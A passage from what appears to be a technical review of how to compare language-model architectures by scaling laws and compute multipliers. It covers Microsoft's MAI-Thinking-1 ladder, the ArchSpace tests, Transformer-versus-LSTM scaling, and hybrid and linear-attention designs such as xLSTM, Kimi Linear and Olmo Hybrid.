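Qwen3.5's lead shrinks as compute grows, and the two curves cross soon after 10²¹ FLOP. Its fitted exponent is larger, about 0.12 against 0.10, which would widen its lead if the floors were equal, but its fitted floor is also higher, about 1.7 against 1.5.

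Whether Qwen3.5's lead fades is less certain. Wang and colleagues trained four runs beyond the fitted range. Qwen3.5's losses were 0.2 to 0.3 percent lower than predicted and OLMo3's were 0.3 to 0.5 percent higher, so the lead was larger than the curves predicted. Each error was 0.005 to 0.012 nats, several times the predicted lead at 10²¹ FLOP. In the best measured runs, the lead fell from 0.043 nats at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.034 at 10²⁰, a much gentler decline than the curves predict. A team that dropped Qwen3.5 because of the predicted crossing would be relying on two fitted loss floors that nobody can measure.

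### Microsoft's pretraining ladder

Microsoft AI used these multipliers to choose the design of MAI-Thinking-1. Its ladder has eight models, from 365 million active parameters (3.9 billion in total) to 35.6 billion active (about a trillion in total). The number of layers determines the rest of a model's shape. For example, a 12-layer model is 1,024 units wide and a 78-layer model is 6,656 units wide. The team trains all the models in a comparison with the same number of tokens per active parameter. When a change beats the baseline, the team adds it to the baseline, and the next candidate has to beat the improved ladder.

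One test compared Microsoft's layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts and dense layers, with the more common layout, which has experts in every layer. The table gives the multipliers of two versions of the common layout over Microsoft's, averaged over several kinds of text. In the second version, every token also passes through one shared expert.

| Candidate | Multiplier in FLOP | Multiplier in training time |
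|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them shared | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The version with a shared expert was 3 percent better than Microsoft's layout when measured in FLOP but 18 percent worse when measured in hours on Microsoft's chips, so the team kept its own layout. The shared-expert version therefore performed about 20 percent fewer operations per second (0.82 / 1.03 ≈ 0.80).

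A second test varied the number of experts while keeping eight active for each token. Compared with 256 experts, the compute multiplier averaged about 1.19 for 512 experts and 1.35 for 1,024. It varied by kind of text, and with 1,024 experts it was about 1.41 on general knowledge and 1.13 on languages other than English. Microsoft nonetheless chose 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model. The multiplier measures only training compute, so the design with the highest multiplier can still be the wrong choice.

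Microsoft ran most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, near the compute-optimal region for its models, but it typically trains its main models at 500 to 1,000, which saves compute when people use them. MAI-Thinking-1's base model had 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main training phase, or about 865 tokens per parameter. The multipliers therefore come from shorter training than the main run, and from much smaller runs. The layout test used models of up to 2.6 billion active parameters, and at 150 tokens per parameter the largest would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the main run. A choice based on the 18 percent difference in training time would probably still be right for the main run, but one based on the 3 percent difference in FLOP could easily be wrong.

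### Why Microsoft ranks models by held-out loss

Microsoft ranks its candidates by their loss on text it kept out of training, although benchmark scores are closer to what users want. It uses nearly 40 test sets, many of them private. These include the company's own code, commissioned solutions to advanced mathematics problems, and trivia questions. Code counts for half of the combined score, mathematics and other science for 17.5 percent each, general knowledge for 10 percent, and other languages for 5 percent.

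Developers compare architectures by loss rather than benchmark scores partly because loss takes less compute to measure. It can be computed with the same operations as training, while a benchmark with written answers makes the model generate text one token at a time and sometimes needs a second model to grade it. Loss also depends less on skills unrelated to the architecture, such as handling a multiple-choice format, which small models often can't do. One mathematics benchmark requires the answer in a particular kind of box, and one set of programming problems mixes two line-ending conventions. Details like these can make a model fail even when it knows the answer. Public benchmarks also leak into training text. Microsoft noticed that data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, and it suspects that leaked questions were the cause.

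The weights still affect which architecture wins. A design that helps with code but slightly hurts everything else would win under Microsoft's formula but might lose under another company's. All the models must also split text into tokens the same way, or their losses per token would not be comparable.

### ArchSpace's public tests

Company reports rarely describe failed designs. Wang and colleagues built ArchSpace partly to fill that gap, and contributors must publish their failed trials and search choices along with their results. Every candidate is compared with a published baseline on the same training text, tokenizer and test data, at five compute budgets: 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The four smaller runs together add only 44 percent to the compute of the largest.

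Contributors can choose how thoroughly to tune the candidate. The run counts in the table follow from the suggested search sizes.

| Level of tuning | What the contributor searches | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the candidate copies the baseline's best settings | 5 |
| 2 | Four to six model sizes at each budget | 20 to 30 |
| 3 | Model sizes, with a grid of 16 learning rates and batch sizes for each | 320 to 480 |

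Wang and colleagues recommend the first level only for a candidate that closely resembles its baseline.

The baselines were fitted with the Skaling formula, plus a term for the loss added by a poor learning rate or batch size. On the four runs that used two to ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, the average error was 0.32 percent. An error of that size corresponds to about 8 percent of the compute on the OLMo3 curve near 10²¹ FLOP, so a forecast at that scale can't show which of two designs is better if they differ by 3 or 4 percent.

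The second stage of the test trains models of about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or around 130 to 160 tokens per parameter. The longest ladder runs at that size used 10 to 14. The Qwen3.5 law overestimated the loss of all 11 runs in this stage, by about 1 percent on average. That is three times the error of the forecasts for larger models, although the total compute was similar. The curve, which was fitted near the compute-optimal point, predicted loss better for bigger models than for longer training. Microsoft also moves to longer training between its ladder and its main run.

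The 11 runs differed only in learning rate and batch size, and they show two more ways to pick the wrong winner. Before the learning rate came down at the end of training, the run that finished first was in eighth place, and the run in first place finished last. The run with the lowest loss, 2.488, also didn't have the best score on ArchSpace's main set of benchmarks. It scored 27.9, while a run with a loss of 2.494 scored 28.0. On seven further measures, the lowest-loss run never came first among the three runs compared. This is weak evidence of a real disagreement between loss and benchmarks, because a tenth of a point is negligible and most of the multiple-choice scores were close to the 25 percent that guessing would give. Scores like these support Microsoft's preference for ranking small models by loss.

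### Conditions for a fair comparison

Developers can compare two architectures by the FLOP or the hours each needs to reach a given loss. Microsoft counts FLOP by default because engineers have had years to make established designs run fast, so comparing by time puts new designs at a disadvantage. However, counting FLOP can overrate a design that will never run well on hardware. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares two optimizers, Muon and the standard AdamW, on models of four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss in the same number of steps at every size, but each step took longer, and through much of training AdamW reached a given loss in fewer hours. A team that has to launch next month on the chips it owns should compare by time, while a team deciding which design deserves a year of engineering has more reason to compare by FLOP.

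Some gains vanish because the researcher tuned only the baseline. When Chen and colleagues gave their improved Transformer the standard one's settings, the smallest model's loss rose by 0.008 nats and the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning can also make a constant gain appear to shrink as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, describe earlier work in which Muon's multiplier over AdamW fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models reached 1.2 billion parameters. They got a multiplier of about 1.4 at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by using rules that adjust the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the network. With the wrong rules, the gain shrank quickly as the models grew.

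The first two levels of tuning in ArchSpace carry this risk for the candidate. A candidate that wins with borrowed settings is probably better, but one that loses might have won with a different learning rate. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, recommends finding how each design's best learning rate and batch size change with the budget, then comparing the designs along their own compute-optimal curves. It also warns that runs can be too small to be informative. In its tests on sprays of particles from collisions, the power law appeared only after a few hundred million examples, and losses from smaller datasets were little help in predicting results at scale.

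*SMELT* compares a looped mixture of experts with an ordinary one that has nearly the same compute per token, total parameters, and memory for keeping track of earlier text during use. The looped design saved 6.8 to 18 percent of the training compute, a multiplier of 1.07 to 1.22, and the saving rose with scale. Its benchmark scores improved by more than the loss predicted, so ranking the two designs by loss alone would have undervalued it.

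The multiplier can depend on context length, the amount of text a model handles at once. The sparse design in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* uses less compute for attention, whose share of total compute grows with context length, so the design's multiplier grows too. Tests on short passages would therefore undervalue the design for a developer who plans to train on long documents. Loss on short passages may also be a poor predictor of how well a model uses long ones. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 7-billion-parameter models in which short-context measurements predicted long-context ability poorly, so ArchSpace's second stage continues training at 64,000 tokens of context.

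When two architectures have different scaling exponents, the compute multiplier between them changes with scale, so it is meaningful only alongside the loss or compute at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM is 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower loss.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits loss surfaces to AdamW and Muon and predicts that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With the published constants, the formula gives Muon a loss about 0.016 nats lower than AdamW's at 1.2 billion parameters and about 0.002 nats higher at 7 billion. The typical errors of the two fits, on the runs they were fitted to, were 0.003 and 0.005 nats, so the predicted crossing is well within the error of the fits. Qiu and colleagues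 note that developers have since used Muon successfully on models with a trillion parameters.

Two designs' errors may not cancel, as the ArchSpace runs showed, so a comparison needs an interval for the difference itself. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval for each design's loss relative to the Transformer's, but the interval comes from resampled runs, so it is probably too narrow. Developers can measure a small gain more reliably by training both designs at the largest compute budget they can use twice, with several random seeds if possible. In the worked example, a difference of 0.005 nats between seeds at 10²¹ FLOP would change the multiplier by about 5 percent, so a single pair of runs could confirm the 49 percent gain but not a 3 percent gain.

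## The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs

Transformers replaced LSTMs in language modelling soon after 2017, and several groups have since measured how the gap between them changes with scale. They agree that Transformers are ahead on text, but disagree about whether the lead is a fixed factor in compute or grows with scale. The answer determines how much a developer could have learned from a small test in 2017 about the large models that followed.

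### Where in a text the LSTM falls behind

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on the same collection of web pages, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters outside the embedding table. They measured the loss separately at each position. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage, but had higher loss on later tokens, where a good prediction can draw on hundreds of earlier ones.

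The gap therefore depends on the length of the passages. Suppose the two models tie on the first 64 tokens and the LSTM is 0.3 nats worse on every token after that. The average gap is then 0.15 nats on passages of 128 tokens and 0.28 nats on passages of 1,024.

Doing well on early tokens doesn't take much capacity. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on eight-token passages, and even modest-sized models did better on the very first positions than their largest models trained on 1,024-token passages. Equal performance on early tokens is therefore weak evidence that two designs are equally good.

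The comparison was between models with the same number of parameters, so it shows where the LSTM does worse but doesn't give a compute multiplier. Comparing models with the same compute instead can reverse a result. When the same group tested Transformers that reuse their layers, they did slightly better than ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary Transformers with the same FLOP.

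### Do the exponents differ?

The main evidence for equal exponents comes from two studies of how loss falls as training data increases. In the first, Hestness and colleagues found matching exponents for two designs, but both were recurrent, and they tested no Transformer.

Two architectures can also have the same data exponent but different compute exponents. In the same experiments, the best model size grew as D^0.69 for a two-layer LSTM and D^0.78 for a four-layer LSTM, where D is the amount of data. If every model reads its data the same number of times, compute grows as D^1.69 and D^1.78. Dividing the shared data exponent of 0.0656 by these powers gives compute exponents of 0.039 and 0.037. The two-layer network's compute multiplier over the four-layer one would then rise by about 13 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, even though the two data curves are parallel.

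Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, studied machine translation from English to German with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs of about 300 million parameters each: a Transformer with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, a decoder-only Transformer, and a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. They fitted

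L = α·(1/D + K)^p

where D is in millions of sentence pairs and K reflects the limited capacity of the model. A single exponent p of 0.285 fitted all three designs. Bansal and colleagues concluded that extra data can make up for a slightly worse architecture.

According to the fitted constants, the hybrid needs about 8 percent more data than the standard Transformer to reach the same loss, but only while data is scarce. Its K is larger, 0.078 against 0.057, so its loss is about 3 percent higher at one million sentence pairs and 11 percent higher at 512 million. With unlimited data, a hybrid of this size would level off at a loss of about 0.97, and the standard Transformer has already reached 0.88. Only a larger hybrid could close the gap. The hybrid is also half Transformer, and Bansal and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for very different designs.

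The first direct evidence of a steeper curve for Transformers came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both designs at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next fraction of a second of sound. With a shared irreducible loss of 0.306, the compute exponent was 0.197 for the Transformers and 0.167 for the LSTMs, so halving the reducible loss took about 34 times the compute for a Transformer and 64 times for an LSTM. These exponents imply that the Transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM grows by about half with each tenfold increase in compute.

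The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the two scaling curves cross. However, Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for all model sizes and both architectures, so part of the difference in slope may come from tuning.

### A scaling ladder on text

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compared Transformers with LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and one-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, split into 128-token sequences, with 40 training tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the remainder.

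The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. By the multiplier formula for designs with a shared floor, the Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. The table shows the multipliers the group reports.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 nats (total loss 5.3) | 7.9 |
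| Reducible loss of 2.5 nats (total loss 4.4) | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | About 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), divided by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Compute typical of 2023, divided well between parameters and tokens | About 1,300 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 3.7, the gain Gundlach's group calculated from correcting Kaplan's rule at 2023 compute.

All the models in the experiment were weak. A total loss of 5.3 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5 percent, and a loss of 4.4 nats corresponds to 1.2 percent.

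The group also trained an older style of Transformer, undoing four later changes to the activation function, the normalization, the method of marking token positions and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four changes as a fixed gain. Together the changes gave a gain of only 1.33 times, while multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55.

The small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would matter in a long extrapolation. If it is real, the newer Transformer's advantage grows by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 1.7 over five such increases. The group reports error margins on these exponents that are much smaller than the difference, so either the refinements help slightly more at larger scales or the margins are too narrow.

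### A theory of fixed exponents

A theory from MIT may explain why the refinements give a constant gain. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's Transformers fix the exponents, and that details of the design change only the coefficients, which set the height of the curve. One such feature is the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If the theory is right, a new activation function or optimizer gives the same multiplier at every scale, so a developer can measure it in small runs.

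Liu and Gore allow for other classes of model with different exponents, and they did not test LSTMs, so their argument doesn't conflict with a steeper curve for Transformers. But it does raise doubt about how long the curves measured by Gundlach's group will keep their slopes. The theory predicts a compute exponent of one sixth, or 0.167, nearly twice the 0.093 measured on the small Transformers. Liu and Gore find that their prediction fits two published sets of much larger Transformers well. They suggest that the loss falls more slowly early in training, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the exponent at that stage depends on the data. Models with losses of 4 or 5 nats may well be in that early stage. If the Transformer's curve later steepens and the LSTM's doesn't, the gap at 2023 compute would be larger than extrapolated. If both steepen, it could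 be smaller.

### How far the curves were extended

The largest Transformer run in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷. The comparison at 2023 compute therefore extends the Transformer's curve by a factor of about 65,000. The fitted constants imply that an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the Transformer, which extends the LSTM's curve by a factor of more than 100 million. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model extrapolated by a factor of about 300.

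Even the multiplier of 29 is partly a forecast, because an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, roughly ten times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment.

Small changes in the exponents therefore change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues multiply 352 by 3.7 and by a further 2.6, for the four refinements and for mixtures of experts, to get a total gain of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate by other researchers was 22,000. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues make the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller.

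| Method of changing the exponent gap by 25 percent | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed | 485 | 35,860 |
| Keep the power law's coefficient fixed | 17 | 2.16 million |

The first row is the fairer test, because the second also changes the predicted losses at the scales where the group has measurements. Even in the first row, the highest total is 74 times the lowest. The drop from 6,930 in the first version of the paper to 3,360 is small compared with this range.

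The ranking of the causes is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. In every case the group tried, switching from LSTMs to Transformers and dividing compute better together accounted for most of the gain. The comparison with LSTMs is therefore much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage is large and growing than it is for any particular figure at 2023 compute.

The assumed floor of 1.9 has little effect on the fitted exponents because the models' losses were so far above it. For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment whether the two designs have the same floor. On the fitted curve, the Transformer at 2023 compute is about 0.8 nats above its floor, so if the LSTM's floor were 0.8 nats higher, no amount of compute would let the LSTM match that loss. Droppo and Elibol used the same floor for both designs on speech, which is some reason to expect equal floors,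 but they assumed that value when they drew the curves, and sound is a different kind of data.

### Was the LSTM given a fair test?

Gundlach and colleagues had reason to use a single layer, since one-layer LSTMs beat two-layer ones at every size in their runs and had a higher exponent. But the best depth probably changes with scale. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which gives one or two layers at the widths tested on text and ten at a width of 2,560. The extrapolation keeps a single layer up to 10²⁵ FLOP, a scale at which nobody would build a one-layer LSTM.

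The small LSTMs also used most of their compute in the output layer. The largest was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table held 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The model used the same table at the output to score every token, which took about 94 percent of its compute. In the largest Transformer, the table held less than half of the parameters. An LSTM would have to be about 6,300 units wide for its recurrent layer to use as much compute as its output layer. The measured exponent therefore describes LSTMs that do very little recurrent computation, and it may not hold for larger ones.

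Two choices about sequence length bias the comparison in opposite directions. During training, the group cut off the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens, a standard way to save memory, so the LSTM had no direct signal for learning connections between tokens further apart, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens. But 128 tokens is short, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the LSTM would have fallen further behind on longer sequences.

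Tuning is probably the largest source of doubt. The group searched eight learning rates at each of 11 widths for every design, which is more even-handed than many comparisons. But the trial runs were very short, and the best learning rate for a short run may not suit a long one. Most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets.

One of those settings is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. The 2017 study recommended it, but at a width of 64, the best LSTM with dropout had a loss of 6.5 nats, and the best one without it had a loss of 5.9. By the fitted law, that difference is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, as much as the Transformer's whole advantage at the first threshold in the table. Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, but they acknowledge that other unexplored settings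 could shrink the gap between the architectures or even change the slope. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers.

### Progress depends on the reference model

When a multiplier grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that all use mixtures of experts and are trained with more compute each year. They assume that a mixture of experts is twice as efficient as a dense Transformer at every level of compute. Efficiency then improves by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't improve at all relative to the dense Transformer.

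The Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows in this example entirely because of larger compute budgets, since nothing new is invented after the first year. The compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year, which, with the fitted exponents, raises the multiplier by 60 to 70 percent a year. A developer who already trains Transformers gains nothing from this increase, because its own baseline benefits from the extra compute in the same way.

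By the same reasoning, developers with small budgets benefit less from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress they could account for amounted to about a 20-fold efficiency gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels.

### What a small test would have shown in 2017

A developer who trained both architectures on text with about 10¹⁵ FLOP would have found the Transformer ahead by a factor of roughly eight. That would have been enough to choose the Transformer, but a single test would have suggested that the factor was the same at every scale. Tests on short passages would have understated the gap further, and the average loss would not have shown that the Transformer's advantage was in the later tokens.

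A short ladder of training runs at increasing scale would have shown more. Between the two loss thresholds in the table, the Transformer's compute rises about thirtyfold and its multiplier rises from 7.9 to 29. Extending this trend to a run with another hundred times the compute gives a multiplier of about 170. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the forecast would be about 100 or 340. The developer would have had only a poor estimate of the gain, but the Transformer would still have been very clearly the better choice.

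A team in 2017 could have run such a ladder. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip that Nvidia introduced that year. But they knew more about tuning and about dividing compute between parameters and tokens than a team in 2017 would have, so the earlier team would probably have measured noisier curves. It would also have seen a larger gap between Transformers and LSTMs in training hours than in FLOP, because LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips.

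Small tests could have led a team to choose the wrong architecture for speech. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs were ahead of the Transformers at small sizes, so a team that tested only those sizes would have kept the LSTM. Tests at several sizes would have shown the Transformer catching up, but only if the largest runs were big enough to distinguish the difference in slope from noise.

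## Hybrid, recurrent and sparse alternatives to the standard Transformer

Few developers still consider a plain LSTM, but they do choose between modified Transformers, some of which bring recurrence back. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including a mixture of experts and an approximation of attention that uses less compute, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. It found that the best design changed with scale. Most current designs are meant to reduce the compute that attention uses on long texts.

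### Why long texts are expensive

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, put the operations for one layer at

2·d·T²

where T is the number of tokens and d is the combined length of the lists that the layer compares, usually equal to the model's width. The 6ND rule leaves these operations out.

A typical dense Transformer has about 12d² parameters per layer, so each layer performs about 24d² operations per token, plus 2dT for the attention comparisons. The comparisons therefore add a fraction T/(12d) to the compute estimated by the 6ND rule.

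| Context length (tokens) | Extra compute at width 1,024 | Extra compute at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 67% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 11 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,048,576 | 85 times | 21 times |

Memory is also a problem, because the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, at 32,000 tokens a common form of attention stores 128 mebibytes per layer, attention limited to a window of 4,096 tokens stores 16, and a modern recurrent layer stores about 1.

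Sliding-window attention looks only at the most recent tokens, so the compute per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Linear attention and modern recurrent layers replace the stored keys and values with a fixed-size table S, which they update and read like this:

S_t = γ·S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ, output = S_t·q_t

k, v and q are the key, value and query of the current token, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old entries fade. Lightning Attention fixes γ in advance, and Mamba-2 computes it from the current token. Gated DeltaNet also erases what the table already holds under a similar key before it writes the new value. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous output, so the chip must process tokens one at a time. The gates in these newer layers depend only on the current token, so a chip can combine many updates at once. But the table has a fixed size, like an LSTM's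 memory, so exact details of a long text get lost. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers.

Sparse attention applies the ordinary attention calculation only to selected passages. Lai and colleagues at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built a version in which a small scoring step rates blocks of 128 tokens and each token attends to the 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens. At a context of a million tokens, this cuts attention compute 28.4-fold. The scoring step still covers every earlier token, and by the paper's formula it accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining compute, so the saving can't exceed about 32-fold at any context length.

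### xLSTM against dense Transformers

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute throughout the range of 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The group develops xLSTM and includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM.

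The xLSTM's advantage over the Transformer depends heavily on how the group counted compute. The group replaced the 6ND rule with a count that includes attention's comparisons, and most runs used a context of 8,192 tokens. This count is fair, since the Transformer does perform those operations. But when the group plotted the compute-optimal models' loss against their size, both designs fell close to a single line, and both used similar numbers of tokens. An xLSTM therefore predicts about as well as a Transformer of the same size but takes less compute to train, so the same compute can train a larger xLSTM. Under the 6ND rule, the two designs would probably have looked about equal.

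xLSTM's lead should also shrink as models get wider at a fixed context length, because comparisons between tokens then make up a smaller share of the Transformer's compute. The fitted exponents are consistent with this. The Transformer's exponent was slightly larger, at 0.047 to 0.050 against 0.046 to 0.047, at each of the five ratios of tokens to parameters for which the group reports both designs. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that xLSTM's compute multiplier falls by 5 to 13 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. But the differences are close to the rounding error, so they are weak evidence that the Transformer would overtake xLSTM at any particular scale. A longer context favors xLSTM. When the group raised the context length as far as 16,384 tokens, the compute-optimal Transformer became much smaller, while the compute-optimal xLSTM hardly changed.

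Some of the set-up favored xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe that the group had developed for an earlier xLSTM. The Transformer baseline was dense with full attention in every layer, making it weaker than the hybrid and sparse models that many developers now train. The group measured only loss and left long-context tasks to future work.

The speed of the finished models may matter more to a developer than the training curves. With a 16,000-token prompt, an xLSTM produced its first token 30 to 50 percent sooner than a Transformer of the same size. After that, its time per token didn't depend on the length of the prompt, and at 16,000 tokens the largest xLSTM generated text faster than the smallest Transformer. The tests used one GPU handling one request at a time, without the optimizations companies use to serve many users.

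### What a loss curve can hide

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a full-attention Transformer with six hybrids that alternate full attention with a more efficient mechanism. Three hybrids used sliding windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the others used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. They fitted one scaling law to ordinary loss and another to a soft metric for long texts that focuses on tokens that are hard to predict without distant context.

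The seven loss curves were nearly identical. The long-text curves differed widely when training data was scarce, and the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst, but they converged as training went on. Judged by loss alone, the designs would have seemed nearly equal at every budget.

Average loss can hide a model's failures on long documents. Suppose that 2 percent of tokens depend on something thousands of tokens back, and that a hybrid is 0.5 nats worse on those and no worse on the rest. Its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. With the floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.1 from the earlier worked example, a run at a loss of 2.5 could make that up with about 18 percent more compute, so the hybrid looks only modestly worse even though it loses track of long documents.

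To find the source of the long-range ability, the group took trained hybrids and limited how far back each kind of layer could use tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens made long-text prediction much worse, while limiting the cheaper layers, even recurrent ones, made little difference. The group concludes that the full-attention layers do the long-range retrieval, and that the cheaper layers mainly affect how quickly the full-attention layers learn to do it. A window of 2,048 tokens already covers most of what helps predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little pressure to use more distant tokens, an effect the group calls "Large-Window Laziness".

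Its benchmark results show the same split between short and long texts. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long passage. The third design in each group drops the position signals from the full-attention layers.

| Total parameters | Design | Average on short tasks | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 billion | Full attention | 38.1 | 25.1 |
| 0.22 billion | Hybrid with 128-token window | 38.0 | 35.3 |
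| 0.22 billion | Same hybrid, no position signals | 37.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.66 billion | Full attention | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| 0.66 billion | Hybrid with 128-token window | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| 0.66 billion | Same hybrid, no position signals | 41.3 | 52.9 |

The ordinary hybrid beats full attention by 10 points on RULER at the smaller size but trails it by a point at the larger size. All of these models are tiny, and the group trained them on at most about 100 billion tokens. It also used a 16,000-token context from the start, whereas developers usually train on short passages first and lengthen them later. The finding that the designs converge may not hold at a thousand times the compute.

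### Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid

Two developers have published scaling ladders for hybrids that they went on to train at larger scale. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, say that the design beats full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. The Chinese version of their report, *Kimi 线性* (2026), describes a ladder of five mixtures of experts with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, trained on 39 to 128 billion tokens. With C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fitted curves are

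Full attention: L = 2.3092·C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: L = 2.2879·C^(−0.0527)

The team summarises the gap between Kimi Linear and full attention as a compute multiplier of about 1.16. The 6ND rule puts training compute for the models in the scaling ladder between about 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and over that range the two curves give a multiplier that falls from 1.18 to 1.14. If the trend continued, the curves would cross at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That forecast depends on a difference of 0.0009 between two exponents, which a little noise could reverse. The comparison also favoured full attention, because the team tuned the full-attention models carefully and gave Kimi Linear the same settings.

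The team then trained both designs with 3 billion active parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 19 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for full attention. The two tied on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Kimi Linear averaged 54.5 against 52.2 on a group of long-context tests. A third model, which used Gated DeltaNet for its low-compute layers, beat full attention on MMLU-Pro but scored lower on the long-context average. The ranking of hybrids therefore depended on text length, as it did for Qiao and colleagues at a much smaller scale.

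Moonshot has since scaled the design up to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, counts 69 linear-attention and 24 full-attention layers in it. A newsletter article, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, puts K3's gain in scaling efficiency over the previous generation at about 2.5-fold. That figure covers every change, including new connections between layers and a new arrangement of experts, and the ladder gives little reason to credit linear attention with much of it. K3's million-token context is probably the better argument for linear attention. In the earlier 48-billion-parameter model, Kimi Linear generated text up to six times faster than full attention at that length.

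*Olmo Hybrid* reports the better-controlled test. The Allen Institute for AI replaced the sliding-window layers in its Olmo 3 Transformer, which make up three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers. It first trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters at 10 to 160 tokens per parameter and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each design. With the exponents fixed at 0.22 for all the designs, the constant B in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. Because the data term falls so slowly as training data increases, this 12 percent difference means the Transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data to match the hybrid's data term.

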